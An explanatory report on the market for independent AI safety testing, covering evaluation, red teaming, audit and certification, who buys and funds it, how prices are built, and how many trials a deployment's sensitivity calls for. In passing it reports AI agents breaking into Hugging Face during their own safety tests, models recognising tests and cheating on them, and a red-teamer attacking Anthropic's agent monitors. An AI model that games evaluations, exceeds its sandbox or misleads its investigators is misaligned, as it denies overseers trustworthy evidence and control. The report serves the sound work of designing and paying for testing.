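# Markets for AI safety testing: pricing, certification and incentives for thorough work

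## What is sold in AI safety testing, and who buys and supplies it

AI safety testing is the search for ways an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, for example by helping someone break into a computer network or by acting outside the limits its operators set. The companies that build AI systems do most of this testing themselves. Outside organisations do the rest, some for a fee and others funded by donations. The market for outside testing is small but began to grow fast in 2026. Testers in this market sell reports and certificates, whose value depends heavily on how thorough the testing was, which readers usually cannot tell.

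Two events brought the market to public notice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during their own safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) discusses the incident alongside a wider shortage of time and computing power among testers. At the end of September, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The promise is voluntary and does not specify what an auditor or an evaluator would do, although the two jobs differ.

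### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, certification, accreditation

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. It pays for access to a language model from a frontier developer, a company whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. The bank then adds its own instructions and connects the model to customer accounts. Before launch, it wants someone outside the bank to test the chatbot.

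The broadest service the bank can order is an evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The tester might ask the chatbot 500 questions about fees and loans and count the wrong answers, then ask a second set requesting other people's balances and count the leaks. The result is a score under stated conditions, and the bank can run the same questions again after an update.

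In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail by acting as adversaries or careless users. A red teamer may pose as a customer who has lost his password, hide instructions in an uploaded document, or keep pressing for an hour after the first refusal. The buyer gets a list of failures and the steps that produced each one. AI developers also order red teaming of their own defences. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, reports in its *Updates* that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI.

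An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. The bank's auditor would read the log of past incidents, ask who can change the chatbot's instructions, and check whether staff hold the weekly reviews promised in the bank's policy. The bank could fail the audit even if the chatbot answered all 500 questions correctly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from a test of one component in isolation. They propose four assurance levels, or grades of how much confidence an audit supports. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice in AI, and the top two are not yet technically feasible.

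Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a named system or company met a named standard on a given date. The bank could show this statement to customers who would never read a test report. If the bank replaces the underlying model a week later, the certificate is still true but much less useful. Accreditation is a higher authority's approval of the testing or certifying body itself. The bank cannot judge whether a certifier is competent, so it asks whether somebody with more knowledge has checked. California has begun to build an accreditation system, with standards for independent verification organisations (private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems) and a registry of auditors.

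People in the field use these words loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", although much of what they do is evaluation or red teaming in the senses given here. The difference matters to buyers because a bank that orders an audit and receives 500 scored answers does not learn who can change the instructions.

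### Why the buyer cannot judge the work

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example, because the car runs but the owner never learns whether it needed the new part. Safety testing is also a credence good. A bank can check a serious failure reported in its chatbot by repeating the conversation, but if the tester reports no serious failures, the chatbot may be safe or the tester may not have searched hard, and the report can look the same either way.

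Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the share of such chatbots that have a serious flaw and *d* the chance that a given tester finds a flaw that is there. After a clean report the chance that the chatbot is nevertheless flawed is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 30%, a clean report from a thorough tester, who finds nine flaws in ten, lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4%. A clean report from a light tester, who finds two in ten, lowers it only to about 26%. If a bank thinks it is equally likely to have hired either one, a clean report leaves its estimate at about 16%. It will pay both testers the same middling fee, so the thorough one earns nothing extra for the additional work.

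Waiting does not settle the matter either, because a year without incident may only mean that nobody attacked the chatbot. If something goes wrong, the tester can reply that the attack was new or that the bank had changed the system since the test. The tester may well be right, since Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

AI testers face a difficulty that mechanics do not. Models have become better at recognising tests and cheating on them, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios. A model may therefore get a clean report because it detected the test and behaved well, so even an honest and diligent tester may not know what the result is worth. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how models behave outside the specific settings of the test. He also pointed to fairly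 strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and did not conclude that testing is useless.

How serious these problems are depends on who is reading. A frontier developer has its own testing teams and hires the same outside testers repeatedly, so it can judge their skill. The bank can do much less of this, and its customers can do none of it. The public cannot easily compensate by reading, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, often give little detail about how a tester reached a result.

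Testers can volunteer the missing facts. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model but that it received four. SecureBio also cited AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluation, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The disclosure is unusually frank about how far SecureBio's results can be relied on, and other testers have no obligation to make one.

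### The buyers and what they want

A customer may order a test to find faults, to reassure somebody, or to satisfy a rule. Most customers have more than one of these motives, and each calls for a different amount of work. A customer who wants to find faults wastes money on a lazy tester, but one who needs a document to show others gets the same document from that tester sooner and probably for less.

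Frontier developers are the most visible customers. They use the results to fix problems and then test again before deciding whether to release, and outside testers bring specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Developers also publish the results, which helps their sales and public standing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test for show, to calm the public, without sincerely wanting to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, sees a drawback in such requirements, because organisations that test in order to comply tend to do the minimum. Both are probably right about different companies, since a mandate makes firms test that would otherwise have done nothing, but gives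 the others a minimum to settle for.

Rules currently play a small part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies provisions for third-party evaluation in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in an Illinois statute, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois requirement is for an audit in the sense above, because the auditor checks compliance with the statute. It does not prescribe how much anyone must test a model. Access to unreleased models still depends on the developers' consent, and as Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side."

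Firms that deploy someone else's model, like the bank, want something narrower. A frontier developer's report on whether its model could help build a weapon is little help in predicting whether a chatbot will quote the wrong mortgage rate. The bank needs tests of its own system, with its own instructions and data, plus any of the developer's findings that bear on its use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that developers and adopting firms receive full findings on their own systems, and the findings relevant to their use on any systems they incorporate. The bank would then not have to pay to repeat the developer's tests. Adopting firms get less attention than frontier developers, but as Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI pointed out to Axios, most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and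 news organisations.

Governments write the rules that make others buy testing. They also read results that are already public. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists leaderboards, technical reports and audits as the channels through which regulators see them. Governments also buy expertise because they don't have enough of their own. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work in this area, says that the American and British government testing institutes and the EU's AI Office have to subcontract or rely on outsiders even to carry out their basic mandates. For example, the AI Office pays METR for technical assistance on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

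Insurers would be natural customers for AI safety tests, but so far most don't buy them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurance against catastrophic AI risk is hard to offer today because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging the risk. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their coverage, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. An insurer's interest in a test usefully differs from a developer's because the insurer pays when a clean report turns out to be wrong. But insurers need to know how likely and how large a loss is, and a list of failures or a pass mark doesn't provide that information.

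### The suppliers in late 2026

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations.

Small research groups, most of them nonprofits, do the best-known work. METR studies how far AI agents can act on their own and whether their developers could contain them. In 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It also wrote reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, work that is closer to an audit. Apollo Research also evaluates frontier models. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a smart misaligned model would do harm during training or internal tests, so testing just before public release comes too late. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry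 body. SecureBio covers biology.

Commercial evaluators sell to a wider range of customers. Vals AI builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with scores) for particular industries, which the bank in the example might use to choose a model. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), its staff grew from eight to about 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. EquiStamp does commissioned work. Its chief executive told Axios that the company was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, which it could not responsibly build without first buying information about unpublished software flaws. Irregular specializes in security, where AI testing overlaps with the older trade of penetration testing, in which a client hires people to break into its own network. According to the Fortune commentary,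 established cybersecurity firms and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary skill.

Consultancies have also entered the market, bringing many staff and existing clients. In September Anthropic announced that it would host employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as embedded evaluators. These are outside testers who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools.

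The main government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some models before release. Developers give them access voluntarily and have no duty to act on their findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this weakness was tolerable in 2023 but no longer is.

METR's accounts show most clearly how quickly money has arrived. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC's October report compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, a figure from METR's most recent filing with the Internal Revenue Service; ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page indexes those filings. The commitments are a little over five times the contributions, but the two are not directly comparable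 because the filing covers one year, while commitments may be paid over several. For example, in October 2024 METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work. This was more than METR's total contributions that year, so the 2024 filing cannot have included all of it.

A better comparison may be with what METR thought it could use. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for roughly $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work, or about $15 million in total. The later commitments come to nearly five times that. None of that money comes from AI companies, because METR does not accept their funding, though it says it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

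METR no longer lacks money, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it lacks talent. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a count of about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. By October, METR's website still listed fewer than 50 full-time staff. AI developers also want to hire most of the people who can do this work, and many of those people have already worked for one, so new donations will not quickly fix the shortage.

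### Who pays for the outside tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the most systematic study of evaluation funding. It traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 with any outside involvement, or roughly two per system card.

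The outside share is also less varied than it may appear from that number. The same evaluators assess several developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to assess it. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds the evaluators. Some concentration of funding would occur by chance in a field this small, but the study finds significantly more than chance allocation would produce.

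Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, fits the pattern. Its *Funders* page shows a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Such donations free an evaluator from relying on the companies it assesses, but several evaluators could shrink at once if one or two large donors change their priorities.

The mapping's main limitation, according to its abstract, is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Hidden funding could make the true concentration higher or lower. Disclosure depends at least partly on commercial interests. In a separate study of evaluations by developers and outsiders, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) learned from interviews that developers give low priority to publishing information such as data sources and costs unless product adoption or compliance depends on it.

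Citation counts also don't measure effort. A three-week red-teaming exercise and an afternoon with a standard question set could each count as one of the 519 evaluations, so the 68% share of entries may be far from the share of work. Because the study starts from the system cards of frontier models, it leaves out tests that deploying firms commission for their own products, such as the bank's chatbot.

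## What testing costs, and how the price rises with a model's capability

Few outside tests of AI systems have a public price. The available evidence comes from sellers' price lists, government tenders and researchers who recorded their computing bills. Most of these figures cover only one or two parts of a test's total cost.

### The parts of a price

As a rough formula,

price = (scoping + expert days × day rate + trials × cost per trial + secure access + liability) × (1 + margin).

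Scoping means agreeing which version of the system to test, which harms to look for and what counts as a failure. Expert days go into designing attacks, carrying them out, reading the results and writing the report. A trial is one attempt at one task, and most of its cost is the charge for running the model. Secure access means keeping the model, the test materials or the client's data from leaking, which may take a few dummy accounts or a locked room. Liability covers insurance and legal work in case someone blames the tester for a flaw it missed or for damage done during the test. A commercial firm adds a profit margin, and a nonprofit needs a similar margin as a reserve.

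The table shows what two testing engagements would cost, using invented numbers. The first is a test of the bank's chatbot from the previous section, in which the tester asks 1,000 questions five times each. The second is a pre-release test of a frontier model for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. The tester runs 300 long tasks, with ten attempts at each, under three set-ups (safeguards off, safeguards on, and safeguards on with extra tools for the model).

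| | Bank's chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 2 days at $1,500 = $3,000 | 20 days at $3,000 = $60,000 |
| Expert work | 10 days at $1,500 = $15,000 | 200 days at $3,000 = $600,000 |
| Trials | 5,000 at $0.05 = $250 | 9,000 at $50 = $450,000 |
| Secure access | $1,000 | $150,000 |
| Liability | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Margin at 20% | $4,050 | $272,000 |
| **Price** | **$24,300** | **$1,632,000** |

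A few of these invented figures have some basis. Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* listing on G-Cloud, the British government's catalogue of cloud services, offers the work at £950 to £1,250 "a unit a day", where a unit is presumably one consultant. The chatbot's day rate is roughly in that range. The frontier rate is higher because AI developers compete for the same people. METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 comes to nearly $2,300 for each of 220 working days, before overheads. The $50 cost of a trial is within the range researchers have measured, from under $2 to several hundred dollars.

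Expert time, including scoping, makes up about three-quarters of the chatbot price, and the trials about 1%. Doubling the number of trials would add $300 to the bank's price and $540,000 to the frontier developer's. To save money on the bank's job, a tester therefore has to cut skilled hours, while on the frontier job it can also save a great deal by running each task fewer times. Neither price includes fixing the flaws and testing again.

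### Ways of charging

A tester who charges by the day earns more by taking longer, whether or not the extra days turn up anything. The client bears the risk of slow work, so they will usually want to cap the number of days. One advantage of a day rate for safety testing is that the tester doesn't lose money by following up an odd result late in the job.

A tester paid a fixed fee for a fixed scope keeps whatever it saves by finishing early. This is harmless when the client can check the work, such as a painted wall, but a client who cannot tell a thorough search from a light one may get a less thorough one. Small public contracts often take this form. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology bought a review of how the AI Security Institute (AISI) assesses risk, and the department's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records offers ranging from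 £63,542.92 to £64,000. Such a narrow range suggests that the bidders knew the budget. If so, they competed on what they would do for the money, and the department had to judge those promises before any work began.

Automated testers often charge a fixed fee per run. HiltLock sells red teaming on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, at $500 a run. A full run takes 12 to 24 hours and tries 27 families of attack on one live system. The fee is due when the run starts, so HiltLock earns the same from a shallow run as from a deep one, though a deep run presumably costs it more in computing. It does promise to tell customers what it could not test. Human checking and scheduled retests cost extra. HiltLock also warns that the price varies with the system's complexity, so $500 is a starting price for many buyers.

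Tumeryk, another seller on the same site, charges $500 a month to scan a company's language models. The subscription includes 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each further million costs $20. This suits a bank that changes its chatbot every week, because another scan within the allowance costs nothing extra and nobody has to approve a new purchase. Within the allowance, the seller profits most when the client rarely scans. Beyond it, the seller earns more when the client uses more tokens, so a scan full of long, near-identical prompts brings in more than a few well-chosen attacks.

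These listings give only three sellers' asking prices. They do not show what anyone paid or whether the tests found much, and neither product on the Amazon site had any customer reviews.

Developers can also cover testing costs by donating credits. These let a nonprofit run large tests that it could not otherwise afford, and since extra trials cost the tester nothing, they remove the temptation to skimp on repeats. But the developer decides how many credits to give, and free use makes testers less likely to monitor spending. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole the credentials for one of its model accounts and spent about $600,000 worth of developer-donated credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. The Stack's *How a vibe coded app let hackers use 600k* attributes the delay partly to the free access. METR says its staff were used to very heavy usage and spurious error messages,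 especially when testing unreleased models. The two explanations are compatible, since a $600,000 bill would have been hard to overlook even for staff used to heavy usage.

No single pricing method rewards thorough searching. A buyer can do better by combining methods, for instance by paying a fixed fee for a minimum number of expert days and trials, plus a day rate for following up anything suspicious. Bounties, which pay only for failures found, have different faults and need separate treatment.

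### What researchers have measured

The best public record of computing costs comes from tests of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, which covers the models but not the labour of some 30 authors. They used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run, so Tumeryk's monthly allowance would cover 43 runs if it counts tokens in the same way.

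Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later and slightly larger set of results from the leaderboard, reports a median of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of the benchmarks. On GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant must answer with web searches and other tools, a single run cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the agent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website. The most expensive agent answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another answered 57.6% for $1,686. A large computing bill is therefore poor evidence of a thorough test, because the money may have been spent on a wasteful set-up.

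These figures mostly cover one attempt per task, which is weak evidence of reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run could fall to 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, agents would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks. They evidently handled some tasks dependably and others by luck, and a single run cannot distinguish the two. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000.

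Safety testers need repeats even more, because they are looking for rare events. If a failure occurs with probability *q* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a failure occurs on average once in a hundred trials, running 100 trials gives a 63% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance takes about 300 trials. At five cents each, 300 trials of the bank's chatbot cost $15. At $50 each, 300 trials of a single task cost $15,000.

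After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days in total, according to their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned on two days, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Citing TIME, TNW says the computing came to about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment for the assessment, according to a statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

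Most of that computing went on reading, because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and many had worked for days. Greenblatt wrote that the volume made it impossible to understand what had happened without relying heavily on AI tools. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $330 for each agent in the incident. Three people were on site for six days, and those 18 days of expert time at most would cost $54,000 at the invented frontier rate of $3,000 a day. The computing cost more than seven times as much, although the comparison leaves out any work done elsewhere. It also values the credits at the customer price, and OpenAI probably spent less than that to run its model.

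The $400,000 was the cost of an inquiry into an attack, not a routine test, so it should not be used to budget for the next model. But testers will face the same cost wherever they let agents work for days and then need to know what the agents did.

### Why capable models cost more to test

A weak model is cheap to test. If it cannot explain a basic laboratory technique, nobody needs to spend a month finding out whether it could guide someone through a whole procedure. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and testers have to use tasks that resemble real work, which take longer to run. The next table shows each benchmark's cost per task, calculated from the costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

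| Benchmark | One task is | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | a piece of scientific data analysis | up to $77 | up to $0.75 |
| Online Mind2Web | an errand on a website | up to $1,610 | up to $5.40 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | a reported software fault | up to $1,600 | up to $32 |
| MLE-Bench | a machine-learning competition | about $5,500 | about $73 |
| PaperBench | the replication of a research paper | about $9,500 | about $475 |

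These rows come from different models and agents, so they don't cleanly measure how task length affects price. They also cover tests of general skill, whereas a safety tester would look for dangerous skill. Even so, the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain a gap between under a dollar and several hundred. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs of the same order from a separate leaderboard, where one pass over a benchmark of software faults cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Developers repeat such passes dozens of times while building an agent.

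People also have to set long tasks and show what good human performance looks like. For RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering, experts made 71 attempts at tasks with an eight-hour limit. If each attempt took a full working day, the attempts would cost about £89,000 at the top of Razorthorn's range, before any model had run. The tester can reuse the human results only until the tasks become too easy for models.

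Fewer people can do the testing as the questions get harder. Many consultants can check whether a chatbot leaks account balances, but far fewer experts can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and governments already rely on those experts. SecureBio, for example, won a share of a European Commission contract for biological evaluations after an earlier award from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). In cybersecurity, materials are scarce too. EquiStamp needed unpublished software flaws for a harder benchmark, and the cost of testing should include the price of such materials as well as the testers' day rate.

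Better safeguards also raise the cost of testing. If an attack gets through with probability *q*, the tester needs 1/*q* attempts on average to see it succeed, so halving that probability doubles the average number of attempts. The tester may also have to test the model twice, once with its safeguards off to learn what it could do, and once with them on to learn what users can get out of it. Some safeguards are tested by thinking of a way around them, as a METR staff member did in three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring systems, and testers doing that work cannot simply buy more attempts.

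Secure access costs more for more capable models because there is more to steal. A leaked test of a frontier model may contain working attack methods, details of a dangerous biological procedure, or a route into an unreleased model, whereas a leaked test of the bank's chatbot would embarrass the bank. The theft at METR involved credits on publicly available models and began when a researcher accidentally exposed a key. The same mistake with an unreleased model could do more harm than a $600,000 loss, and a client will expect the tester to pay for protection against it. Insurance against the tester's own mistakes should cost more for the same reason, though no public premium shows how much more.

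### Government tenders by area of risk

Government contracts should show whether more specialised tests cost more. The most useful is the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender of 2025, in which the Commission's AI Office sought outside help to assess general-purpose models. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one area of risk and involve similar tasks. For each of these lots, the contractor holds workshops on how harm could occur, sets thresholds, builds private tests for the Commission, briefs it on new developments, and carries out red teaming and other complex evaluations on request.

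*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the budget for each lot. SamuelK works in EU procurement support and wrote it to interest safety researchers in bidding.

| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Offensive cyber risks | €2.0 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
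| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The sum matches the €9.08 million in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, but licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Romanian listing of the tender from July 2025, gives a total of €9.33 million, so the value of at least one lot may have increased.

Compared with the manipulation lot, the cyber lot has a budget two-thirds larger, and the lots on weapons and loss of control each have budgets 50% larger. This order fits the idea that scarce experts and secure facilities drive the price, but the evidence is weak because the Commission set the budgets before seeing any bids, and the amount of work differs between lots. More importantly for a price list, the lots divide the work by kind of risk, so they do not show how much more it costs to test a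 strong model than a weak one for the same risk.

The budget for the first lot has to cover many specialists. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work by FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, with two partners and three subcontractors. Their expertise covers biology, nuclear and chemical threats, risk modelling and evaluation engineering. If the budget stayed at €1.8 million, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year. Britain planned to spend more per year on a narrower subject. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) estimates £950,000 for 12 months of help with chemistry and biology evaluations, including studies of how much a model improves what people can do. The yearly sums are very different although the risks are similar, and a tester could not work out a standard price from either.

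### What pulls prices down

The price of running a model of a given ability falls quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, though he says it is unclear whether the trend will continue at that pace. Even at the nine-fold rate, a trial that costs $50 today would cost under $6 in a year for a model of the same ability.

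The price of testing a fixed level of capability falls over time, which helps anyone testing last year's level. It helps much less with a new frontier model, because the tester needs the newest model at its current price and has to run it for a long time, as recent models do better with more computing. The price of testing at the frontier is rising, and Cottier thinks thorough and timely evaluation of frontier capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The results of an expensive early test are useful beyond the model tested, since many people will soon be able to afford the same capability.

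Testers can also run fewer or shorter trials. For benchmarks made of single questions, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed. *EarlyEval* instead predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. In tests on three agent benchmarks, it saved a substantial share of the steps and kept success rates and rankings close to those of full runs.

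Such methods work better for choosing a model to buy than for testing safety. The filter removes tasks that almost every past agent failed because they add nothing to a ranking, but a new dangerous skill would first appear on those tasks. Stopping a run early could also miss harm, since an agent might finish its coding task as predicted and then delete a backup. Testers could save money by using these methods to screen ordinary models and keep full-length runs for the few harms that matter most.

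Automation also replaces some expert days. HiltLock's $500 automated run costs less than one day of a Razorthorn consultant's time, and HiltLock says it covers most known attack patterns. People are still needed to deal with new patterns and to check the automated reader. OpenAI's investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident. Having another developer's model read the same material would have provided a partial check but added to the bill.

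Sharing results would save money without making testing less thorough. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that developers, academics and auditors each pay for overlapping runs and then publish a single score, which nobody else can build on. If the first tester released full records in a common format, the second could spend its budget on new attacks. Records of dangerous capabilities cannot go on a public website, so approved testers would have to share those only with each other.

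### What a price list by capability would need

Developers' own safety policies already commit them to more work as their models become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, defines a High and a Critical level of capability in areas such as cybersecurity. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Automated tests give a first reading, and slower work such as expert red teaming backs it up. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in method, or after six months' worth of further fine-tuning and similar gains. Neither policy specifies how many days an outside tester should work or what it should charge.

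A price list for outside tests could use the same structure. It would first need separate capability bands for each area of risk, because a model may be strong at hacking and weak at biology. The thresholds that the European Commission is buying could help define these bands. A cheap screening test would then place each model in a band. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cyber screen has 100 tasks and that the top band starts at a score of 50%. A model that scores 42% could still belong in the top band, because the margin of error on 100 tasks is about ten percentage points either way, so its true level could be 52%. Such a model would have to be placed in the higher band or given a longer screen at extra cost.

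The developer has a reason to want a low score, since the lower band is cheaper. It can get one without cheating by giving the model poor tools or little time, or by leaving its refusals switched on during a test of what it can do. The tester should therefore choose the tools and the time limit, and have access to a version of the model that does not refuse.

It would be better to define each band by effort than by price. The top cyber band might require 100 expert days, ten attempts at each of 200 long tasks, and a secure facility, with each tester free to quote its own price. When computing gets cheaper, testers can lower their quotes without doing less testing. The required work would also depend on how the buyer uses the model, because the same failure has different consequences for a bank and a games company.

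Finally, the list needs a rule for retesting. Screening every new version would catch most moves up a band. At the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s $1.84 a run, a screen of 100 tasks would cost $184. Harder tasks might raise that to several thousand dollars, still much less than the cost of a full test. The screen should also be rerun when the developer gives an existing model new tools or more time to work, because either can make it more capable without new training. A model that moves up only in cyber would need the larger cyber package but no new biology tests. Developers will object less to frequent screening if they pay only for the additional work when a model moves up a band, and testers will have to reuse earlier results to offer that price.

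## How the sensitivity of a deployment sets the amount of testing

Deployment sensitivity is how much harm a failure would do in a given use, counting its severity, the number of uses and who is exposed. A price list based on capability alone leaves this out, so it would require the same testing for a travel company's chatbot and an agent that pays invoices if both ran on the same model. When a buyer can tolerate a fairly high rate of failure, they can use simple arithmetic to work out the number of trials from the sensitivity. For the worst harms, the same arithmetic gives more trials than anyone could run, so the buyer needs other evidence.

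### From a tolerated loss to a number of trials

Suppose that people use a system *N* times a year, that each failure costs *L* on average, and that the buyer will tolerate an expected loss of *B* a year. If a share *p* of uses fail, the expected yearly loss is *N* × *p* × *L*. Keeping this within *B* requires

*p* ≤ *B* / (*N* × *L*).

The tester then has to show that the failure rate is below this limit. By the formula in the previous section, a system that fails at exactly rate *p* would pass *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants enough trials that a system this bad would pass them all only 5% of the time:

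(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is accurate enough even for small tests. After zero events in 20 cases, it gives a 95% upper limit of 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives the exact limit as 13.9%.

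Combining the two formulas gives *n* ≈ 3*NL*/*B*. A product that doubles its users therefore needs twice as many trials, even if the model has not changed.

The next table applies this to three invented products. Each has a tolerated loss of $100,000 a year and costs $2 per trial to test, close to the $1.84 average that Kapoor and colleagues recorded for agent runs.

| | Travel chatbot | Payments agent | Biology assistant |
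|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Loss per failure (*L*) | $100 | $50,000 | $1 billion |
| Highest acceptable failure rate (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Trials without a failure (3/*p*) | 3,000 | 150,000 | 30 billion |
| Cost of the trials | $6,000 | $300,000 | $60 billion |

The travel company can easily afford its test. The payments firm might pay $300,000 for its test, since its agent handles up to $5 billion a year. Nobody can run the biology test, because it would need as many trials as the number of times the product is used in 30,000 years.

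The 95% figure means that a system failing at rate *p* or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

A test with failures can still support the claim, but it has to be longer. With one failure the tester needs about 4.7/*p* trials, and with two about 6.3/*p*, so the travel chatbot would need roughly 4,700 or 6,300. The buyer and tester should agree on the number of trials beforehand. If the tester adds trials after each failure until there are enough to support the claim, a bad system gets several chances to pass. If the developer repairs the flaw, the tester should restart the count because the system has changed.

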